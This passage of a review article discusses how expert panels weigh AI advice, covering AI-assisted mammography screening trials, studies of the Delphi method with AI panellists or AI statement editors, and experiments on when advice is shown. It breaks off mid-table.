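The 2025 analysis covers 590 fewer women and 34 fewer cancers than the 2023 report, so the women it leaves out must have been an unusual group. Leaving them out hardly changes the figures for cases flagged only by the AI. The 2023 totals imply 1,898 such cases, with 87 recalls and the same 19 cancers.

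### Other explanations for the low recall rate

The panel may have had good reason to be stricter with exams that only the AI flagged. Two radiologists had already looked at those images and found nothing suspicious, which is evidence against cancer. In their 2023 report, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing this nudged the panel towards dismissal. But the rate of 1.0 per 100 already reflects the two normal readings, and it was still no lower than the rate for a single radiologist's flag.

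Another explanation in the 2025 paper, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, is that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to radiologists. The panel may therefore have looked where the AI pointed and seen nothing. It would then have to decide whether to trust a warning it couldn't confirm, much like a committee that hears a fact only one member knows.

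A panel with a single standard could produce the gap between 22 and 3.4 cancers per 100 recalls, even though the gap looks like the clearest sign of a double standard. Suppose the panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems to be at least 2%. If the women flagged only by a radiologist include many with a 2% to 5% chance, the panel will recall a fair number of them and seldom find cancer. If the women flagged only by the AI include many with almost no chance of cancer and a few with a 20% chance, the panel will recall only those few and find cancer in about a fifth of them.

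Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how many of the dismissed women had cancer. When both radiologists had flagged an exam and the AI had not, the panel found cancer in 2.5% of the women it recalled. If the panel applied a single standard, its threshold for recall was therefore a cancer risk of at most about 2.5%, and fewer than about 45 of the 1,800 women it dismissed after a lone AI flag should have had cancer at the time. A higher number would show that the panel held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. A lower number wouldn't rule this out, because the panel could still have dismissed a few high-risk women among many low-risk ones.

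Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. The last women joined the trial in June 2022, but the team does not seem to have published this analysis yet.

### A score that was not a probability

The panel did not receive calibrated advice. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is easy to mistake for a percentage chance of cancer, but only 246 (about 8%) of the 3,162 exams that scored 53.4 or more led to a cancer diagnosis. The researchers chose the 53.4 cut-off using older images so that the AI and one radiologist would together find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

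Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, used the same product and followed the vendor's advice to treat any score above 10 as suspicious. A score of 30 would therefore have counted as suspicious in their study but not in Stockholm.

The panel could have been given better numbers from the trial's records. On average, an AI flag led to a cancer diagnosis in about 1% of cases if neither radiologist agreed, 10% if one did and 28% if both did. These figures are too low, since they count only cancers found after the panel recalled a patient, but the panel would at least have learned from them that the meaning of a flag depends heavily on whether the radiologists agreed with it. It is hard to say whether this would have led to more recalls, since "about 1%" may sound less alarming than a score of 54.

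### What happened to women whom panels dismissed

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. In one version of the procedure, two human readers had judged each exam, while in the other an AI tool made by Google replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then discussed the exams that needed arbitration, the British name for the consensus discussion.

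The study counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, in the following three years or at the next screening. Many of these cancers may not have been visible at first, so the detection rates are low.

| | Cancers flagged before arbitration | Cancers recalled after arbitration | Healthy women correctly not recalled, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 96.5% |
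| One human reader and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the version with the AI flagged about 70 more of the 723 cancers than the version with two human readers, but after arbitration it led by only about nine. Arbitration also removed thousands of false alarms, which was its purpose. Judging from the percentages, the pairs in the version with the AI dismissed flags that the AI or the human reader had raised on about 4,000 women. About 3% of these women had a cancer that doctors found at the time or within 39 months, compared with about 0.6% of the women whom neither had flagged, so the dismissed flags still contained information.

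It's less clear that the pairs could have used that information. Warren and colleagues examined 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged and the pairs had dismissed. For 84 of them, experts had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a pair that saw no cancer there was right about that area. In the other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer, and in 24 of those it had marked nothing else. These 24 are the cases where the pairs most likely gave good advice too little weight.

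The pairs were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI. They had older mammograms of the same woman in 75% of the 93 cases, compared with 51% overall. Comparing new images with older ones normally helps, but it could mislead if a slow-growing cancer had changed little since the last screening. The readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have made them more or less careful than they are at work.

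In Stockholm, by contrast, the AI marked the right spot in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. But those 19 include only cases the panel agreed to recall, probably because it could see something at the marked spot. The British study also included the dismissed cases, which is why its results for the AI are less favorable.

### Programmes where panels accepted more warnings

A German screening unit used an AI in nearly the same way as the Stockholm hospital, and its panel recalled far more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women. Two radiologists and an AI called Transpara read each exam independently. A panel of two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's results, then discussed every exam that either radiologist or the AI had flagged.

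*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger German study with a different design. Radiologists at 12 sites could choose to use a viewer with AI support. They first read the exam without help. If they judged it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. They could accept or reject the alert, and if they accepted it, the case could go to a consensus conference.

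| | Share of all exams the AI flagged | AI flags that a radiologist had not made | Recalled | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 5.5% | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22 | 1.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 8.0% | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 1.5% | 2,233 | 24.2% | 38 | 9.1 |

Lehnen's German panel recalled almost four times as large a share of the cases flagged only by the AI as the Stockholm panel did, but found about the same number of cancers per flag. If the Stockholm panel had dismissed many cancers that further tests could have found, the German panel would probably have found clearly more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the Stockholm panel missed many cancers by being strict, because the German figure rests on ten cancers and the two programmes used different AI systems, cut-offs and age groups.

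Even when the AI correctly flags a cancer, the finding may not help the woman much. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Lehnen's study were of a type that usually grows slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues say screening may find some cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type.

The alerts in Eisemann's study were much rarer and much more often right. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, about half, even though each alert contradicted a judgment they had just made. Of the women concerned, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. The other radiologist may have flagged some of these exams anyway, so the 204 cancers can't all be credited to the AI. Experts still seem willing to accept machine advice that is infrequent and often right. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening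 Mammography* similarly attributes differences in recall rates to the cut-off and the way programmes settle disagreements, not to the algorithm. Across six studies, recalls with AI ranged from 21% lower to 13% higher than without it.

### When the AI sees nothing wrong

Panels also seem to discount an AI's advice that an exam is normal. In Stockholm, when both radiologists had flagged an exam and the AI had not, the panel recalled 360 women to find nine cancers. Further tests may have been the only way to rule out what both radiologists saw, but 40 recalls per cancer is high compared with four for the AI and one radiologist together.

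In Eisemann's study, the AI tagged more than half of all exams as normal. Only radiologists who used the AI viewer could see these tags. Panels still discussed some of the tagged exams because a radiologist had found them suspicious.

| | Tagged exams that panels discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 8,032 | 1,905 (24%) | 20 |
| No radiologist used it | 5,454 | 1,162 (21%) | 25 |

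Panels recalled about the same share of these women whether or not a radiologist could see the tag, so the tag doesn't seem to have reassured the panels. However, radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two sets of exams may have differed in other ways.

Experts do heed an AI's "normal" reading if they see it early enough. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read and discussed 758 exams, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI support. With the AI, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also missed 23 more of the 379 cancers. Without it, they recalled 57% of the women in this cancer-heavy set, compared with 31% in the original screening, and the AI moved their recall rate part of the way towards the original one. In Stockholm, by contrast, the radiologists saw the AI's opinion only after two of them had recorded their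 own, which fits the laboratory finding that groups are harder to sway once they have their own answer.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Like many other boards that decide about people, all of these panels usually see the outcome of only one of their two decisions. When a panel recalls a woman, tests show whether she has cancer, but when it dismisses her, the hospital learns nothing unless a cancer appears later.

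In screening, the missing outcome is only delayed, since a cancer that the panel overlooked will often show up later. A parole board never learns whether the prisoners it keeps in prison would have reoffended if released. Suppose a model gives each of 100 prisoners a 30% chance of reoffending, and the board releases 40, of whom four (10%) reoffend. The model may have been right on average, and the board may have used its interviews to pick out the safest prisoners. In that case, about 43% of the 60 who stayed in prison would have reoffended. Or the model may have exaggerated everyone's risk, and the 60 would also have reoffended at a 10% rate. The board was wise to depart from the model in the first case and needlessly harsh to 60 people in the second, but its records look the same in both, so they can't show whether the model was calibrated.

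When child-welfare hotline staff use a score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, it is hard to check whether the score was right. If they close a case, they may hear of later harm only if somebody calls again. If they investigate, their visit may prevent the harm that the score predicted, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

A forecasting team that predicts whether a ceasefire will hold until June finds out in June, whatever it predicted. Its forecast usually doesn't affect the result, so researchers can calculate the benchmark weight for any machine forecast the team received. But forecasting records provide little evidence about how a board behaves when a wrong decision can damage someone's health or take away their freedom.

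Researchers can compare strict and lenient panels to recover some of the missing outcomes without waiting years. The Stockholm hospital assigned radiologists to its discussions according to who was available, so strict and lenient pairs probably saw similar cases. If the lenient pairs recalled more of the cases that only the AI flagged, and found more cancers per flagged case, the strict pairs must have missed some. If the lenient pairs found no more, their extra recalls were unnecessary. The Stockholm trial is probably too small for this comparison, though, because there were only 19 cancers among the cases that only the AI flagged. A parole board could make the same comparison if it assigned cases to its members by rota.

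A randomised trial can avoid the problem by comparing whole procedures and following everyone. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the exam and showed them its findings. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups avoided a false alarm. These figures include the cancers that panels dismissed, which the ScreenTrustCAD records leave out. They don't show how much weight the radiologists gave the AI's findings, because the trial changed both who read each exam and what they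 saw.

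## Studies of the Delphi method, with and without AI

The radiologists in Stockholm could see whether a warning came from a colleague or from the AI, and they treated the two differently. The Delphi method hides the source of every opinion. Panel members, who never meet, answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again.

### How a Delphi panel works

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. A typical panel goes through these steps:

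1. Each member privately writes down an estimate.
2. An organiser works out the median (the middle answer) and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and sends both to everyone without names.
3. The organiser asks members outside that range to defend their answers or reconsider them, and passes on their reasons.
4. Everyone answers again, and the organiser can repeat the feedback. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes four questionnaires in all.
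5. The median of the last answers becomes the panel's answer, whether or not the members agree.

In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey explained that anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk, and a calculated result reduces the pressure to conform because every member's final opinion counts towards it.

Suppose five officials estimate how many days a school will take to build, and the true answer is 150. Officials 4 and 5 know from a soil report that the site needs draining. The middle half of the first answers runs from 100 to 150, so the organiser asks Officials 1 and 5, whose answers fall outside that range, for their reasons. Official 1 writes that the contractor finished a similar school in 90 days, and Official 5 mentions the drainage. The table shows two ways the second round could go.

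| | Official 1 | Official 2 | Official 3 | Official 4 | Official 5 | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 90 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 120 | 70 |
| Second round, if 4 and 5 hold firm | 115 | 115 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 140 | 45 |
| Second round, if 1 and 2 hold firm | 90 | 100 | 105 | 130 | 135 | 105 | 45 |

If the officials who read the report are confident, the others move towards them and the median's error falls from 30 days to 10. If the confident officials are those who haven't read it, the error rises to 45 days. The panel's answers converge by the same amount in both cases, so the organiser can't tell from the convergence whether the error has fallen or risen.

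The median moved in both cases because Official 3 found one of the reasons convincing. If everyone had moved part of the way towards 120, nobody would have crossed it and the median would still be 120. An average also stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. A second round can therefore beat the average of the first answers only if some people move a larger fraction of the way than others, and it will do so reliably only if those who hold firm tend to know more. The confidence heuristic depends on the same link between confidence and knowledge.

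### Evidence on accuracy

Dalkey's team tested the method in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. They didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses. Between rounds they usually saw only the median and middle range of the group's answers. Their answers drew closer together, and the group median became more accurate more often than not, though the improvement was small.

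In one experiment, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered some questions face to face and others by questionnaire. The median questionnaire answer was more accurate than the consensus reached in discussion on 13 of 20 questions and less accurate on 7. This difference could easily be due to chance, but Dalkey found similar results in other experiments. When one researcher compared Delphi with forecasting methods people chose themselves, Delphi was more accurate on 13 of 16 economic indices and less accurate on 2.

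The data also gave some support to the idea that people know how good their answers are. How much a student changed an answer between rounds depended on its distance from the median and from the truth, which the student couldn't see. The members' combined ratings of their own competence on a question gave a useful estimate of how accurate the group's answer would be.

Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), reviewed the later experiments. Delphi panels beat a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. If Delphi made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur a little over 1% of the time, and one as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats discussion is therefore much weaker than the evidence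 that it beats simple combination. These counts also ignore the size of each study and how much Delphi won by. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and they warn that the laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. For example, Dalkey's students guessed telephone numbers, which is a very different task from engineers forecasting a technology twenty years ahead.

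### What makes panel members revise

People often revise their answers a lot in real Delphi surveys, but in an experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), they changed only about one answer in ten. The researchers asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level, then read between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, collected from an earlier group. Two thirds of those answers always disagreed with the person's own.

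Given what they could see, participants should have changed their answers far more often. If everyone is right 65% of the time and judges independently, someone outnumbered 12 to 6 should think the majority about 96% likely to be right. Bolger and colleagues connect this stubbornness with egocentric discounting. The yes-or-no format may have added to it by leaving no room for compromise.

Initial confidence, which averaged 77%, did not predict who would change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian football forecasts had found that less confident members changed theirs more readily. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness changed their answers more often. Changes for the worse were about as common as changes for the better, so accuracy did not improve.

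We can learn little about real Delphi panels from that last result, because the opposing majority appeared whether a person was right or wrong. Most people were right to begin with on eight of the ten questions, so always following the majority would, on average, have made a person less accurate. In a real panel, the majority's view is at least some evidence about the truth.

Anonymity also leaves some social pressure in place, since members can still see when most of the others disagree with them. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology research and concluded that a member's stated confidence may signal status instead of expertise, and that consensus itself seems to influence members strongly.

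### Agreement and accuracy

RAND published the harshest criticism of the method, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and wanted organisations to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright's review answers part of this criticism, since by 1999 there were 16 comparisons of Delphi with independent answers. It doesn't help with the many Delphi studies that end when enough members agree and never check the answer against anything.

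Agreement among panel members gives some information about accuracy, at least in the first round. Dalkey found that the average error of a group's median rose in proportion to the spread of the members' independent answers. For a single question, spread was a poor guide to error, with a correlation of only 0.26. It is a worse guide after feedback, since members have seen the median and may have moved towards it only because it was the median. The first-round answers are therefore a better indication of how uncertain the panel is.

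### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues described in 2017, is a variant of the Delphi method that lets members talk. Members research the question and write down a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates, discuss the differences, and each make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so members don't have to agree.

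In the school example, Official 3 could ask how much draining the site needs, and Official 2 could ask whether the contractor's earlier school stood on similar ground. They couldn't get those answers from a median and a couple of written reasons. Members can also bring up unshared facts during discussion, though the hidden-profile experiments show that they often don't.

Hanea and colleagues (2021) and Fraser and colleagues (2023) found that deliberation improved experts' calibration even when all of them had the same background materials. Schneider and Schramm cite both studies in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025).

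One of Dalkey's experiments in 1968 followed nearly the same order, but its results were less encouraging. Twenty-three people gave private estimates on 20 questions, saw the group's median and middle range, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in small groups, mostly of three, and estimated privately a third time. After the feedback, the median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. After the discussion, it became more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. But students guessing almanac figures have few private facts to exchange, so this was a poor test of what discussion can add.

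### An AI as one member of the panel

An AI can join a Delphi panel as an ordinary member. In the school example, suppose a model estimates 150 days. Including its answer raises the first-round median from 120 to 135, and the officials see 135 in their feedback without having to decide whether to trust a machine.

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, a Google team, Speed and Metwally (2025), first tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as concussion, back pain and high blood pressure, using only evidence that was public before each statement. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, though the paper's discussion gives a different figure, 84% of 32 items. The test may overstate the model's ability, because the statements appeared between 2012 and 2024, and an instruction to ignore later sources doesn't remove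 what a model learned in training.

The second test avoided most of that problem. Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia, and Gemini took the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The other statement was about a newer class of sleeping pills. Gemini endorsed it without qualification, but the specialists were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data. In the third test, panels of six senior practitioners rated statements about endurance and strength training. Gemini disagreed with them on 4 of 159 strength topics. On the endurance questions, it chose "neutral" much less often than the practitioners did.

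All of these tests measured agreement with experts, not accuracy. They also can't show how much weight experts give an AI, since the panels in the second and third tests answered only once and nobody revised an estimate after seeing Gemini's. The high agreement also raises doubt about how useful it is to add Gemini to a panel. If Gemini and the specialists all rely on the same published research, their errors overlap, and adding an AI that nearly always agrees with the majority mostly makes the majority view look better supported.

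The consensus standard was also generous. Speed and Metwally counted a "conditional" consensus when members gave different ratings but explained them by compatible conditions. All 159 strength topics reached some form of consensus, but only 60 reached the strictest category, which requires at least 75% of members to be on the same side for shared reasons. A single facilitator made these classifications.

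Several AI members could unintentionally dominate a panel's result. Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (2024), had GPT-4 play 20 experts and compared them with 20 real ones who had rated 23 scenarios for the future of the office. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.64, but the AI averages were about twice as far from neutral, and ratings varied less than half as much between AI experts as between human ones. If an organiser put all 40 on one panel, the tight cluster of AI ratings would have a large influence on the median. The study used an early 2023 model, and a current one might match people better, but copies of one model would probably still resemble each other more than people do.

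### An AI as the whole panel

A Delphi panel made up entirely of AIs costs almost nothing to run and can answer again whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave five copies of a language model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Another AI organised the panel and summarised the estimates and arguments between rounds.

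They checked accuracy on questions with known answers: how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The panels saw the results of all the other agents and had to estimate the missing one. For the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the mean of the others. This is good accuracy, but the panels answered in a single round, so this test did not measure the effect of feedback between rounds, a defining feature of the Delphi method.

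The two-round runs measured only how closely the AI panels agreed with human panels. On one set of questions about how much AI would help someone write malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while a second human panel differed from the first by almost 17. On the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres and the human experts gave 120, and nobody yet knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

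The feedback mostly produced conformity. The five personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question before the feedback and by 0.5 after it. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five job titles on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five experts, and the final spread hardly measures uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

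A mistake in one run shows how alike the personas were. A question about ransomware listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The panel had to estimate the payment itself, but in both AI panels four of the five members started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The researchers found the misreading in the written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been much harder with a human panel. GPT-5.1 then came within 6% of the human median. Without the written reasons, a reader would have taken the four matching answers as a good sign.

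Schneider and Schramm had three AI models forecast real events, using 202 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. The models forecast each event separately, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm measured the group's accuracy before and after this exchange using log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the group's median gave to what actually happened. Lower is better.

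| Panel | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Revision helped a little when the models differed and seems to have had no effect, or done slight harm, when they were copies of one model. The gain in the first row is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It is the only significant result of the four, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The extra information also didn't improve the forecasts, so the study couldn't test whether models benefit from pooling information.

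A more elaborate system called DeLLMphi reportedly did better. According to Nello (2026), *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, it closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between ordinary forecasters and the best human ones on part of a forecasting benchmark.

### An AI that rewrites the statements

Medical Delphi panels usually vote on statements instead of estimating numbers. If too few members agree with a statement, the organisers rewrite it based on the comments and hold another vote. Nello's trial tested whether an AI could do the rewriting. It randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25, which voted on the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% agreed. Human reviewers rewrote the failed statements for one panel. An AI system rewrote them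 for the other, and two people checked its drafts.

| Who rewrote | Passed in round one | Rewritten | Rewritten statements that then passed | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 28 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 26 of 28 |
| AI, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 24 of 28 |

Nello reports that the AI panel's pass rate rose by 39 percentage points and the human panel's by 21. Most of that difference comes from the AI panel's lower starting pass rate. About three quarters of the statements that needed rewriting passed in each panel.

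The trial measured only agreement, which is a doubtful goal for an editor, because a statement can win votes by becoming clearer or by becoming so vague that nobody objects. The human checkers made four small edits to the AI's drafts, and three of them deleted a sentence beginning with "However". Those caveats may have been superfluous, but an editor who only wants votes has a reason to remove even useful ones. No panel voted twice on unchanged wording, so some of the statements might have passed on a second vote without any revision.

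In the first round, before anyone had rewritten anything, one randomly chosen panel passed 20 statements and another passed 13 of the same set. Whether "experts agree" on something can evidently depend a good deal on which 25 experts an organiser recruits.

### Hiding that an answer came from a machine

Since Delphi panels are anonymous, an organiser could list a model's forecast as "Panellist 6" without saying that it came from a machine. This would remove any discount that people apply because the adviser is a machine, but the experiments on individuals suggest that this discount is small and that people sometimes give machine advice more weight than human advice. Egocentric discounting is the larger problem. Bolger and colleagues' participants held on to their first answers even when the other people were anonymous, so hiding the machine wouldn't solve it.

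The disguise could also give the model less influence than it deserves. If the model's error variance is a quarter of one official's and all errors are independent, its benchmark weight alongside five officials is 0.44. As one of six equal panellists, it has a weight of 0.17 in the average. The disguise also hides information that officials could use to judge the model's estimate. They might reasonably move further towards "Panellist 6" if they knew that it was a model with a good record on two thousand past projects, or ignore it if they knew that it had read only the contractor's own documents.

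The honesty objection is even stronger. Experts who join a panel expect the other members to be experts, and may assume an answer comes from experience that a model doesn't have. In Speed and Metwally's insomnia test, the specialists gave reasons drawn from practice and Gemini gave none. Readers of the final report would also believe that six people had reached a view when only five had. An organiser with a stake in the result could add a vote by choosing the model and wording its instructions.

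Nello's trial used a more defensible kind of blinding. All panellists knew beforehand that an AI would rewrite the statements for one of the two panels, but not which one. An organiser could similarly announce that one of the anonymous answers will come from an AI, identify it after the last round, and publish the median with and without it. Panellists might then discount every answer slightly because any of them could be the AI's. No one seems to have measured this effect. Nor does anyone seem to have shown human Delphi panels the same forecast with and without a machine label and scored the revised answers for accuracy.

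A Delphi panel can also avoid the discount openly, because its final answer is calculated. The organiser can collect the officials' estimates, add the model's at an agreed weight, and publish the weight. With the first-round answers above, the officials' average is 124 days and the model's estimate is 150, so a weight of 0.44 gives about 136 days. Nobody has to persuade the officials, but someone has to justify the 0.44, which requires a record of how accurate the model and the officials have been.

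## Trials of interfaces and decision procedures

If an organiser fixes the weight of the model's forecast in advance, the officials' reaction to it no longer affects how much it counts. Researchers have also tried smaller changes, such as showing the advice at a different time or having an AI argue against it. Gains in accuracy from these changes are easy to misread, because accuracy also rises when people simply follow a good model more, as the experiments with overstated confidence showed. A more useful change would lead people to accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often, but few of these trials achieved that.

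### Early or late advice

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice* describes two laboratory experiments in which teams worked on a prediction task. Teams performed better when an algorithm's advice arrived early, because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. The second experiment varied the algorithm's quality. When the algorithm was poor, teams with early advice performed worse because they relied on it more and reasoned less.

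The same thing seems to happen with individuals. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed 597 people clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk briefly, nearly always promising to split a prize, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal it. An algorithm predicted these choices correctly 66% of the time, and people did so 54% of the time. In two of the three conditions, the researchers flagged four of the 20 clips as "very likely to steal" or "very likely to split", either before or after people watched them. Three out of four flags were right, but participants did not know this.

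| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of stealing, clips flagged as unlikely to steal | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Predicted chance of stealing, clips flagged as likely to steal | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Correct predictions, clips flagged as unlikely to steal | 63% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct predictions, clips flagged as likely to steal | 41% | 61% | 47% |

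People who saw the flag first judged 64% of the flagged clips correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw it afterwards. Copying every flag would have made them right on 75%. Greater reliance on the flags is enough to explain the gain, since the flags were much more accurate than the viewers. Those who saw the flags afterwards rated the algorithm as highly as the others did, but were more confident in their own ability.

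Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by whether people received advice before or after making their own judgment. Advice influenced people in all nine studies where it came first and had little effect in the other four. For example, restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the restaurants to visit largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. But the studies differ in many ways besides timing.

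*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who saw an AI's advice together with the clinical information, physicians who saw it after making a first diagnosis, and physicians who had no AI. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and the best calibrated, and those without AI did worst. The physicians who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, which makes this the best evidence that the timing of advice can affect more than how much people rely on it.

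*Who Goes First?* found no such benefit among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The AI gave them only a present-or-absent prediction and a confidence score for each finding, with no reasoning to examine. That may be why answering first helped the physicians tell right advice from wrong but only made the veterinary radiologists less willing to accept advice.

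People's prior knowledge probably matters too. A physician has a diagnosis worth comparing with the AI's, while someone guessing whether a stranger will steal has almost nothing to compare. The building officials are somewhere in between. If one of them has visited the site, the panel should write down what it knows before opening the forecast, but if all three are guessing, the panel loses little by seeing the forecast first.

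Advice on how to work together may need different timing from advice on what to decide. According to Workplace Insight's *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (2017), Colin Fisher of University College London found that groups interrupted with advice during a task shared more critical information and made better decisions than groups that got the same advice beforehand.

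### Forcing people to think first

A "cognitive forcing function" is an interface feature that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by withholding it until the user has given their own. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that such features can reduce overreliance on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), describing that earlier work, notes that people also tended to find the most effective features frustrating or cumbersome.

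*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that forcing functions have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. But in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

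Forcing functions, such as requiring people to answer before they see the machine's advice, are meant for people who accept too much of it. Judge-advisor experiments also require a first answer, and their participants usually give advice too little weight. Requiring a first judgment can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. This may help a committee that tends to accept the model's answer without scrutiny, but it makes things worse for one that already discounts a good model.

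### Revealing support in stages

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Their 27 participants solved abstract visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw a text or heatmap explanation. They could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the AI's answer appeared and was 49% after the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation.

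When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 36% of the time if they had given it the highest. Switching less often when confident makes sense if confident answers are more often right. But some of the resistance was probably misplaced, because these people rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average and got 37% of the puzzles right.

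In two further experiments, separate groups of 20 people received different kinds of support. The AI always answered six out of ten questions correctly. On visual puzzles, every kind of support raised accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences between them. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, one kind did much better than the rest.

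| Shown on the law school questions | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
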